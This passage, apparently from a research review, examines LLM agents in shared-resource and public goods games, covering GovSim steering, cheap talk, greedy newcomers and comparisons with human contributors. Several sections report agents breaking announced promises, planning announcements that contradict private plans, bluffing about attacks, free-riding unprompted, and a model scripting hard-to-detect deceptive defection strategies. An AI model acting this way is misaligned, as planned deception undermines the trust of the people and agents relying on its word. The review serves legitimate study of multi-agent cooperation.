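They then tried steering Llama-3-70B in five-player fishing, pasture and pollution games similar to GovSim, where agents could talk. The table compares a steering direction based on the questionnaire with one based on a single pair of statements about preferring long-term or short-term benefits.

| Setting | Questionnaire: total harvest | Rounds before depletion | Single pair: total harvest | Rounds before depletion |
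|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 289 | 7 | 123 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 9 | 111 | 2 |
| River | 302 | 10 | 108 | 2 |

For comparison, Llama-3-70B groups in GovSim harvested 100 units in each setting without help. When given the sentence that states the limit, they harvested 394 at the lake and 457 at the river, but still 100 on the pasture. The games may differ in detail, so small gaps in harvest mean little. But steering raised the harvest in all three settings without giving the agents a limit, including on the pasture, where stating the limit had not helped.

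The traits and the steering both changed how much the agents took, though neither supplied any arithmetic. This is evidence that the models don't overharvest only because they can't do the arithmetic. But the results don't isolate the effect of foresight. A prompt that describes an agent as willing to make sacrifices indicates what sort of choice to make, and steering may change a general preference for restraint without improving any prediction.

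Stronger steering in the apple game showed that restraint is different from calculating when apples can safely be picked. As the steering strength α increased, the apples lasted longer, but the reward did not keep rising. Llama-3.1-70B agents steered beyond α = 0.1 left apples on the trees even when picking them was safe. At α = 5, Qwen-2.5-72B began to write text unrelated to the game.

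## Talking between harvests: quotas, promises and lies

After every harvest, GovSim agents hold a group chat, where they can tell each other how much fishing the lake can sustain, propose a quota or complain about a neighbour's catch. Piatti and colleagues conclude that this discussion is key to sustaining the resource, but their figures only partly support this. Agents don't have to do what they say in the chat, and in other experiments language models often announced one action and took another.

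### Cheap talk in one round and in many

Economists call such messages cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the messages are not binding, need not be true and do not change the payoffs, so they are not commitments.

A small public goods game from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, shows why selfish players should ignore them. Each player has 5 tokens, and the pool grows by half before the players share it equally. Suppose that five players all announce that they will give everything. A player who honours the announcement earns 7.5. A player who gives nothing while the other four pay earns 5 + 6 = 11. For a set of announcements a, the incentive to break one's word is

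Γᵢ(a) = max uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a),

which is the most that player i could earn by changing only their own action, minus what they would earn by keeping to it. Here it is 11 − 7.5 = 3.5. A selfish player earns most by giving nothing whatever the others do, but also wants the others to give. Every selfish player therefore has a reason to promise a full contribution, and the promise tells the others nothing.

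The fishery in the same paper works differently. Five players each catch up to five fish, and if the total exceeds 15, they all get nothing. Once all five have announced three fish, nobody gains by breaking their word, because a sixteenth fish would leave everyone with nothing. The players only need to settle who takes how much, and they can do that by talking, even in a single round. A kept promise is therefore a sign of good faith only if the player could have gained by breaking it.

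GovSim lies between these two games. In any one month a fisher gains by exceeding the quota, but a patient fisher does better by holding back if the others do too. Discussion can help the group settle on one of the many ways to divide the sustainable harvest, such as ten tons each. It also gives the group a standard for judging catches, so that 14 tons is a visible breach of the quota rather than just a large catch.

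A broken promise is hard to punish, because fishers who retaliate by overfishing also harm the neighbours who kept their word. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) found a similar problem with agents prompted to be honest or deceptive. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents could stop cooperating with a particular liar, and deceptive agents disappeared from the population. In the public goods game, agents could not exclude liars from the benefit, so the liars kept free-riding.

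### GovSim without the discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion only for the four models that had sustained a resource in more than 10% of runs. Testing the weakest models this way would have revealed little, because their groups used up the stock in the first harvest, before any discussion took place.

Without discussion, over-usage rose by 22 percentage points (p < 0.001), from about 24% of harvest decisions to about 45%. Survival time fell by about one month (p = 0.109) and each agent's gain by four units (p = 0.398), but both changes could be chance. The table gives mean survival time in months, with and then without discussion. The figures for GPT-4-turbo again come from rows labelled "GPT-4".

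| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 4.0 | 9.2 → 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 → 12 | 2.0 → 2.8 | 5.8 → 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 10.2 | 3.2 → 4.4 | 3.6 → 3.0 |

Groups lasted longer with discussion in five of the twelve combinations, longer without it in another five, and equally long in two. The two largest differences, for Claude 3 Opus on the pasture and GPT-4o at the river, both favour discussion. Most of the other differences are small given how few runs there were.

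GPT-4o's results at the lake suggest how over-usage could rise so much without a collapse. Without discussion, 32% of its agents' decisions exceeded the limit, yet the lake lasted the full year in every run. This would be impossible if the limit were half the whole stock, as in the paper's formula, because in some month two agents would each have asked for more than half the fish and emptied the lake. The figure probably counts catches above one agent's equal share. Some agents took more than their share while others took less, and the total stayed safe. Equality also fell by 4 points without discussion (p < 0.001), which fits this reading. Discussion at the lake therefore seems to have done more to equalize catches than to protect the fish.

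Besides conversation, the test may have removed information about the other agents' catches, which a moderator, the mayor, normally reads out at the start of the discussion. If the silent agents missed this report, part of the difference comes from the lost information.

### From proposal to breach

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort each utterance in the agents' discussions into one of eight types, which they grouped into three categories. Negotiation (persuasion, consensus seeking or disagreement) made up 54% of utterances, and information (facts, problems or proposed solutions) made up 45%. The other 1% were relational, meaning that an agent excused its behaviour or punished someone.

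One of the researchers labelled 100 random utterances by hand and agreed with the model on 72% of them. The boundary between the two large categories is therefore unclear. For example, a suggested quota could count as information (a proposed solution) or negotiation (consensus seeking). The near absence of punishment is less likely to be a labelling error.

The published excerpts illustrate each step in the life of a quota, though they come from different conversations:

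1. **Proposal.** The five fishers have caught 49 tons, which leaves 51 in the lake. John warns that they are cutting it close and suggests a collective limit. Kate proposes 40 tons a month for the whole group.
2. **Agreement.** An agent's memory records that the community has agreed on a maximum of ten tons per person, so the quota is in front of the agent at the next harvest.
3. **Breach.** Luke, a newcomer whose prompt tells him to care only about money, catches 40 tons. The group's total is 80.
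4. **Response.** John names Luke's catch, reminds him that they all agreed to keep the lake sustainable and asks him to adjust. Luke concedes that he was after immediate returns and offers to discuss a more balanced plan.

Kate mistakenly argues that a limit of 40 tons would produce a healthier population by leaving more fish to reproduce. The remaining fish double each month, but the lake holds only 100 tons, so leaving 60 tons produces the same stock as leaving 50. The lower quota does provide a safety margin, since one fisher could take 18 tons instead of eight without shrinking next month's stock. Piatti and colleagues observed that GPT-4-turbo agents often argue for limits below the sustainable share.

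A catch like Luke's is too large for any such margin to cover. Only 20 tons remain, so the lake will hold 40 next month and the safe share will drop to four tons each. John's only response is to talk. Agents that overfished usually avoided the subject and did not try to negotiate a larger share.

### How often agents keep their word

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues measured promise-breaking in six one-round games with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told a model what moves it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. The models broke 56.6% of these promises on average across the games.

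That figure overstates the harm. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including many in which a player could gain without hurting the group. Models took 72.9% of those opportunities, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense. In the fishery, they often caught fewer fish than announced to keep the total under the limit. The models also hadn't chosen their promises, which may have made the promises easier to break. For most models, the written reasoning in most breaches showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise.

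In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents made their own announcements. Groups of five copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke 97 to 100% of their announcements in the first round, but the share fell to 1% for GPT-5.2 by the ninth round and 8% for Claude by the tenth. Llama agents broke between 83% and 91% throughout. In the fishery, Llama agents broke 10% overall, while the share for Claude agents fell from 95% to 41%.

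More honesty did not necessarily mean more cooperation. In another game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish, so their lying rate had fallen from about 90% to zero, but their payoffs had not changed. The drop in lying in the public goods game could likewise mean that agents had learned to announce small contributions.

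Most of the broken announcements appear to have been planned. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of them contradicted a private plan that the agent had already written. But the prompt has separate questions for what the agent will do and what it will tell the others, which may itself suggest that the two can differ.

### Lies about attacks and the shared stock

GovSim agents have little chance to lie about the past, because the mayor announces their catches. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies lies about the future in a harsher game. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build up industry and armies, and each can attack one neighbour per turn to seize its industry. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, as does any military force that green industry does not offset. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The researchers also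 misled the agents by telling them that they could restore the biosphere, when nothing could.

In some runs, each agent told its neighbours whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. This was the only thing it could misstate, so it could not lie about how much of the biosphere it used.

When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% when it allowed lying. Most false declarations were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and did nothing, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else. Only about 0.4 to 2% of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may honestly change its mind when its neighbours' forces change between the declaration and the attack, so the 44% is closer to an upper bound on deliberate lying than to a measurement of it.

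The shared biosphere lasted better when agents could make declarations, even though they made false ones. On average, 42% of it remained at the end, compared with 26% without declarations, and extinction, the collapse of the whole system, fell from 40% of runs to 7%. But the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%, so the biosphere may have lasted better partly because fewer agents were left to consume it.

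Allowing agents to lie raised the remaining biosphere from 40% to 46% and agent survival from 26% to 40%. Both also rose when agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been. These results provide little evidence about lies about the resource itself, such as a king misreporting the stock.

Accurate information could also harm the biosphere. Agents that started with a large stock preserved 57% of it when they could see how much was left, compared with 73% when they could not. The paper's detailed results show that agents became less careful once they knew the stock was plentiful, although its abstract states the opposite.

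### Friends and enemies in the same chat

Discussion may be of little use to agents that distrust one another. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* added descriptions to the GovSim prompts of the agents' attitudes to one another, their trust in one another's statements, or their response to one another's proposals. The researchers made each relation either fully positive or fully negative and told agents to consider it in all their decisions. They also varied which pairs of agents had a stated relation, but every agent could still take part in the same discussion.

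A single score combines survival time, survival rate and low over-usage, which each count for a quarter, with gain and equality, which each count for an eighth. It therefore doesn't show the separate effects on survival and over-usage. On a 100-point scale, groups of three GPT-4.1 agents scored 81 to 82 points higher with positive relations than with negative ones. For Llama-3.3-70B the difference was 37 to 38 points. Positive relations had a clear advantage in ten of the twelve combinations of model and relation type, and the two exceptions both involved Qwen-3-32B.

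Describing the agents' relations as friendly did not reliably raise scores compared with saying nothing about relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes gained and sometimes lost. Llama gained 41 points when the statements about mutual influence linked the agents in a chain, but only 0.3 when they linked them in a tree. Even telling three agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations.

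The hostile groups had the same rules and the same chance to share calculations as the friendly ones, so that chance alone was not enough. But the harm may not have come through the conversation, because agents make their first harvest before they talk. In the paper's example, a group with partly hostile relations already overharvests in the first month.

### Arithmetic, coordination or commitment

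Talk could help a group because one agent tells the others the limit, because the agents agree on a plan, or because they feel bound by what they have said. The results for Claude 3 Opus on the pasture count against the first explanation. In separate test problems, the model calculated the pasture's limit correctly every time when told to assume equal harvests, and 94% of the time without that instruction. Yet its groups lasted only 2.3 months without discussion, compared with 10.2 months with it. Discussion may still have prompted the agents to do a calculation they would otherwise have skipped.

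Coordination has more direct support. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested four different models in a Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if everyone cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone loses out. Letting each agent send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. An agent can hardly convey a calculation in one word, but it can tell the others what to expect. The players had no reason to break a promise to cooperate, though, so the result does not show that talk overcomes a temptation to free-ride.

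*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compared public and private messages in groups whose members decide how much to contribute. Average cooperation was 59% without communication, 70% with private messages only and 92% with public ones. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than without communication (55.5%). Either kind of message can state a limit, but only a public one lets every agent know that everyone has heard the same plan. Public messages also make broken promises visible to the whole group, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of coordination from that of commitment.

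Models often broke their word in Shi and colleagues' games, so the case for commitment alone is weak. Talk is not always necessary for coordination either, since Yuan and colleagues' prompt led silent agents to divide the lake sustainably. A direct test would give silent GovSim agents the same stated quota every month and compare them with groups that negotiate one. If the silent groups did as well, the benefit of discussion would come from the shared quota, and the promises would add little.

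## Greedy newcomers and mixed groups

Most of the groups described so far consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions. A single greedy member leaves the others without a good response. Suppose the GovSim lake holds 100 tons and one fisher takes 30. The other four can then take only five tons each without shrinking the stock. If they accept this for a year, the greedy fisher catches 360 tons and each of the others 60. If they keep taking their usual ten tons each, the lake regrows to only 60 tons, and the same requests empty it in the second month, leaving each of the four with a total of 20 tons at most.

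Tolerance therefore rewards the greedy fisher, but retaliation leaves the other four even worse off. Collapse also hurts the greedy fisher, who would get at most 60 tons instead of the 120 available under an equal quota. A threat to let the lake collapse might deter a greedy fisher who looks ahead, but only if the threat is believable, and the four would lose by carrying it out. GovSim gives them no other means of deterrence. They have no legal power to expel anyone, and all fishers have equal rights, whereas Borah also studied groups in which one agent may seize the whole pool.

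### A newcomer who only wants money

To test an established group, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth. They prompted the newcomer to want only to make money, not to care whether any fish were left in the future, and to be willing to break rules. The table compares these runs with the ordinary GPT-4o runs.

| Setting | Runs that survived | Mean survival time (months) | Equality |
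|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 12 → 12 | 98.0 → 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 94.7 → 86.7 |
| River | 2 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 90.5 → 42.7 |
| All | 8 of 15 → 5 of 15 | 9.3 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 71.7 |

The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs. If the newcomer had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 46% of the time. The newcomer also cannot have caused all of the collapses, because the mean and spread that Piatti and colleagues report for the river are possible only if at least two of its five runs collapsed before the newcomer's first harvest in month four.

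The four original agents also had a new line in their prompts saying that they cared about their village and its people. The ordinary runs had no such line, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the presence of a greedy member. A better control would add a newcomer with no special instructions to the same four agents.

The newcomer may not have reduced the harvest at the lake. Groups with a newcomer caught 81 tons per agent. The appendix compares this with 109 tons, but that figure matches GPT-4-turbo's ordinary runs, and GPT-4o's own figure was 71. Equality fell in all three settings, as one would expect when one member takes unusually large catches, although most of the fall came from the river.

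In one published run, the newcomer took a large harvest in month four and smaller ones afterwards. Piatti and colleagues attribute the decrease to the discussions, and give the example of John asking Luke to reconsider his catch of 40 tons.

Luke may have accepted the group's norm, but he also had selfish reasons to fish less. Another catch of that size would have emptied the lake, and a fisher who stays within a ten-ton quota can expect to catch far more over the remaining months. Luke may simply have learned this from the conversation. Runs in which the newcomer sees the falling stock but hears no complaint would help separate persuasion from self-interest.

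### Six kinds of uncooperative agent

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) designed more elaborate uncooperative agents in *The Subtle Art of Defection*. They ran GovSim with four agents and made one of them uncooperative in one of six ways. The table lists these behaviours by how quickly a fishery with GPT-4.1-mini agents collapsed, fastest first.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Time to collapse |
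|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes much more than its share | Shortest |
| First-mover advantage | Takes a large amount early, so that others must accept what is left | Shortest |
| Threat | Demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects | Intermediate |
| Panic buying | Overharvests because it fears that others will do so first | Intermediate |
| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises while planning to break them | Longer |
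| Punishment | Holds back until someone exceeds a limit, then overharvests | Longest |

Before each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five month-by-month plans for the chosen behaviour. It discarded any that broke the rules and scored the rest on payoff, persuasiveness, faithfulness to the behaviour and how hard they would be to detect. The agent followed the best plan, which Claude revised after every month. The setup is closer to a stress test than to a sample of how agents would behave on their own.

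The uncooperative agent shortened survival for every model that could keep the resource going beyond the first month:

| Model | Survival time with four ordinary agents (months) | With one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

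The paper's abstract contrasts these collapses with "100% survival" among cooperative agents, but only the two GPT models reached 100%. The figures for uncooperative groups are averages over all six behaviours, so they combine quick collapses with much slower ones.

Some of the damage follows directly from the greedy agent's prompt, which sets a target of more than 200 units and instructs it to deplete the area as quickly as possible. How the other three agents respond is more informative. In one sample plan, the greedy agent takes 25 tons a month. If the others keep taking ten tons each, as GPT agents did in the cooperative groups, the lake is empty after four months. If they cut back to eight each, the total is 49 tons and the lake lasts indefinitely, so the group can survive only if the others let the greedy agent take about three times as much as each of them.

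Punishment lasts longest because it starts only after a violation. In a sample plan, the agent catches six to eight tons a month until someone takes more than eight, then takes 40 tons every month for the rest of the game. If the lake is full, the other three can then safely catch a total of ten tons.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of smaller models in a rich environment often survived longer when they started with selfish prompts, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved.

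### Free-riding that no prompt ordered

Experiments that prompt an agent to be greedy can measure how well a group copes with a greedy member, but not how often such members would appear unprompted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models often free-ride in a public goods game without being told to be selfish.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how such a model affects its partners. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in every possible proportion, and ran each combination 100 times, with ten rounds per run. In each round, an agent either kept its points or gave them to a pool that was doubled and shared equally, so the marginal per-capita return was 0.5.

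Groups of four GPT-4o agents cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but the group's earnings fell with each additional o1 agent. The two models also influenced each other, with GPT-4o giving less and o1 giving more as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% in the first round to below 50%.

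This evidence is much firmer than the newcomer test because it comes from 100 runs per combination. It does not show that reasoning itself causes free-riding, since o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93 of 100 single-round games with extended thinking and in 99 of 100 without it.

GPT-4o-mini's overharvesting is harder to classify. Its catches of 20 tons look like the mistake of dividing the stock instead of the regrowth, but one such agent in a mixed group explained that it had hoped the large catch would help it get ahead. Curvo and colleagues combined this model with stronger ones at the GovSim lake, with three runs per combination:

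| Group | Runs that survived | Mean survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

When strong agents were in the majority, the GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches after the first discussion. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weak ones. But the agents talked only after they harvested, so in groups with three or more weak members, little or nothing was left by the first discussion.

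An agent could urge restraint and still suggest too large a catch. In the published conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent responds to a 20-ton catch by suggesting ten tons each. If the other four had taken ten tons each, the lake would have regrown to only 80 tons, and further catches of ten tons each would have emptied it in the fourth month, about when the GPT-4-turbo groups failed. However, Curvo and colleagues report that the strong agents did underharvest when necessary to prevent collapse. Three runs are too few to show why four DeepSeek-V3 agents could rescue the lake and four GPT-4-turbo agents could not.

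### Agents that always contribute

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested the opposite of a greedy newcomer. In groups of ten, they placed one or two "anchoring agents", simple programs that gave all their wealth to a public good in every round. The other members were GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3 agents, with one model per group. The pool tripled before the ten members shared it, giving a marginal per-capita return of 0.3.

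Without anchoring agents, contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined, by about three percentage points a round in the baseline condition. One anchoring agent almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about one point a round. These figures exclude the anchoring programs' contributions. Showing everyone's individual contributions, instead of only the group average, helped about as much as adding one anchoring agent.

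After ten rounds, each agent played one round with "9 new strangers" and no anchoring agents, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents that had played alongside anchoring agents did not give significantly more than the others, except for GPT-4.1 agents that had played with two anchoring agents when contributions were visible.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation. But the test was harsh, because it removed the partners, the future rounds and most of the agent's memory at once. An agent that carries forward only text has few other places to store a norm. With three runs per condition, the study could also have missed a modest lasting effect.

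They also argue that the anchoring agents encouraged free-riding, because the other agents gave less than they expected the group to give. Much of this shortfall may be arithmetic. Suppose eight agents give 60% of their wealth and two anchoring agents give 100%. For each of the eight, the other nine members give 69% on average, so it falls nine points short without having reduced its own contribution. The reported effects of the anchoring agents on expectations and on giving relative to expectations also add up to about nine points.

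### Selection in small and large groups

Calling a language model for every decision becomes expensive with hundreds of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one, using synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". This produced 9,216 programs that could play in groups of up to 256.

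The programs played 20 rounds of three games without communicating, and chose between two actions in each round:

- **Public goods:** a player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and all players share them equally.
- **Collective risk:** a player keeps one unit or gives it up. If at least half the group gives, everyone receives two units.
- **Commons:** a player takes a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. The stock recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, and disappears in one round if nobody does.

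Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. In every generation, the assistants played and each user compared earnings with another user picked at random. The more that other user had earned, the more likely the first was to copy their choice. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

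| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The selfish attitude comes from a prompt, but users are not instructed to switch to it. It spreads because selfish assistants earn more than collective ones in the same group. Small groups can offset this advantage, because some of them consist entirely of collective assistants and do well. If half the users had collective assistants, about one in 16 random groups of four would be entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 would be.

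Free-riders also lose less in larger groups. A contributor to the public good gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only one thirty-second in a group of 64. In the commons game, one player who takes a double share from a full stock reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by 0.8% in a group of 64. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of a stronger incentive to free-ride. Selection also doesn't account for all of the problems in large groups, since Gemini's commons strategies reached only about 50% welfare in groups of 64 even when all of them were collective.

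A larger population does not have the same effect as a larger group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept groups at six players and tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20, in mixed pairs. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute up to four in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions fall short of the 120-unit target, all players risk losing everything they have kept. When everyone else contributed exactly an equal share, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss the target.

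Suppose the risk of loss is 90%, five players contribute their full share of 20 units, and the sixth contributes 18. The group misses the target by two units. All six would have kept 20 units if the sixth had contributed the full 20. Instead, the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units, which is still more than the 2.0 that each of the others can expect.

When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within a single group of six, the model that contributed least won, and group success fell. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its equal share won at moderate and high risk. Agents in this population could also copy members of other groups, so a low contributor had to compete with players whose groups had reached the target.

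## Contributions to a public good compared with human players

Most of the experiments so far compare models with one another or with what a selfish player would do. Economists also have decades of data on people playing the public goods game, so models can be compared directly with humans. According to *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, people who cannot punish free-riders typically start by giving 40 to 60% of their endowment and give less with each repetition. Affonso cites an average of 37.7% across many human experiments, which is lower presumably because it includes later rounds.

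### How people play

These averages combine several distinct ways of playing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested 140 students in Zurich in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. They asked each student how much they would give for each of the 21 possible average contributions of the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers could determine real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

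In this test, 55% of participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% were free-riders, who gave nothing whatever others gave. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern and free-riding was frequent.

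The Zurich students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and average contributions fell in all six sessions. Large differences between players can persist after such a fall. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* analyzes data in which people gave an average of 6.5 tokens in the first round (standard deviation 7.1) and 1.1 tokens in the 27th. The median contribution was zero from the third round on, but 21% of the players gave something in the last round.

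### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, in which people give somewhat less than they expect others to give. They also found that people adjust their expectations only part of the way towards what the others gave in the previous round. Suppose that every player gives a share s of what they expect from the others, and that after each round they close a fraction w of the gap between their expectation and what they saw. Contributions are then multiplied each round by

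1 − w(1 − s).

If s is 0.8 and w is 0.5 (both invented values), the multiplier is 0.9. Players who at first expect 12 tokens from each other give 9.6 in the first round and 3.7 in the tenth, even though nobody in the group is a free-rider. If s were 1, contributions would not fall.

A free-rider can cause contributions to decline even when the other players give as much as they expect others to give. Suppose three members begin by giving 12 tokens each and the fourth always gives nothing. Each of the three sees the others give 8 on average, so they expect 10 in the next round and give that amount. By the tenth round, they give 2.3 each.

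Economists disagree about how much conditional cooperation explains the decline in human contributions. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes it more to players gradually learning how to earn more for themselves. Fischbacher and Gächter argue against a pure learning account, citing an experiment in which cooperation resumed after the game restarted. But about half of players also look like conditional cooperators when they play against computers and their contributions benefit nobody else, so some apparent conditional cooperation may be confusion about the game.

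People may also change type during a game. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) found that a significant fraction of reciprocal cooperators became unconditional defectors, while the reverse was rare. So a simulation that starts with the right mix of types could still underestimate the decline in contributions.

### Five points of comparison

A group of models can resemble people in some respects and not in others:

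| Point of comparison | Human pattern without punishment |
|---|---|
| Average level | About half the endowment in the first round |
| Change over rounds | A clear decline |
| Spread between players | Some give a lot and others nothing in the same round |
| Response to the return and group size | More giving when the marginal per-capita return is higher |
| Response to others | Many give more when others do, but don't fully match them |

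If the pot's multiplier stays the same, a larger group lowers the return on each token, as in Willis and colleagues' simulations. A fair test of group size therefore has to raise the multiplier in proportion.

The average alone can be misleading, as these invented first-round contributions show:

| Group | Tokens given by eight players | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20, 20, 14, 10, 10, 6, 0, 0 | 10 | 7.3 |
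| Models | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a policymaker uses a simulation with these models to test a minimum contribution of five tokens. If only players who were giving less than five change their contributions, the rule raises the average human contribution to 11.25 tokens but doesn't change the models' average. The policymaker would wrongly conclude from the simulation that the rule doesn't raise contributions.

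Raising the models' temperature could make their choices in a single round as varied as the human players'. But an agent that gives nothing in one round might then give 20 in the next, so the group would still lack persistent free-riders, the players whose behavior the rule is meant to change.

### A similar start and a different course

Many models contribute about as much as people at first, but their contributions do not decline as people's do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran open-weight models in groups of four for ten rounds, with a return of 0.4. The human benchmarks were contributions of 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. Eleven models completed the test, with 30 runs each. Eight of them came within ten percentage points of the human benchmark in the first round, but none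 did in the last. The table shows five of them alongside a simple program that follows a conditional-cooperation rule.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Conditional-cooperation program | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% |

Seven of the 11 models gave more by the end, and three did not change. Only Qwen3-32B gave less, but it started at the level where people finish. The program's decline shows that contributions in this game can fall as they do among people.

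*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reached a similar result with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It tested 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording. Each combination had 24 groups of four, to match data from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size, and the steepest decline in any combination was 0.63 tokens a round.

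These are mostly small models, and the results don't establish a typical level for language models in general. In Affonso's tests, which included leading commercial models, the models' results varied widely, and the human average was near the middle of their range. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

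Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews 15 studies of strategic games and finds a consistent difference between models and people. Only one of the studies included the public goods game. That study compared GPT models with people on MobLab, an online platform for economic games, and found the models more cooperative on average, but Teo could not extract the size of the difference. The review describes models as more fair, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. In a public goods game, being more cooperative means being further from the Nash equilibrium, so almost any difference from people would fit this description.

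Teo proposes a general explanation, in which the human decision is

y = y_strategic + δ,

where y_strategic is the answer from standard game theory and δ is a systematic human departure from it. On well-known games, a model is supposed to reproduce the theoretical answer from its training texts, without the departure. For a one-round public goods game, that answer is to give nothing. The eight models that began near half their endowment clearly did not follow it, so the explanation does not fit this game well.

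### Too little difference between players

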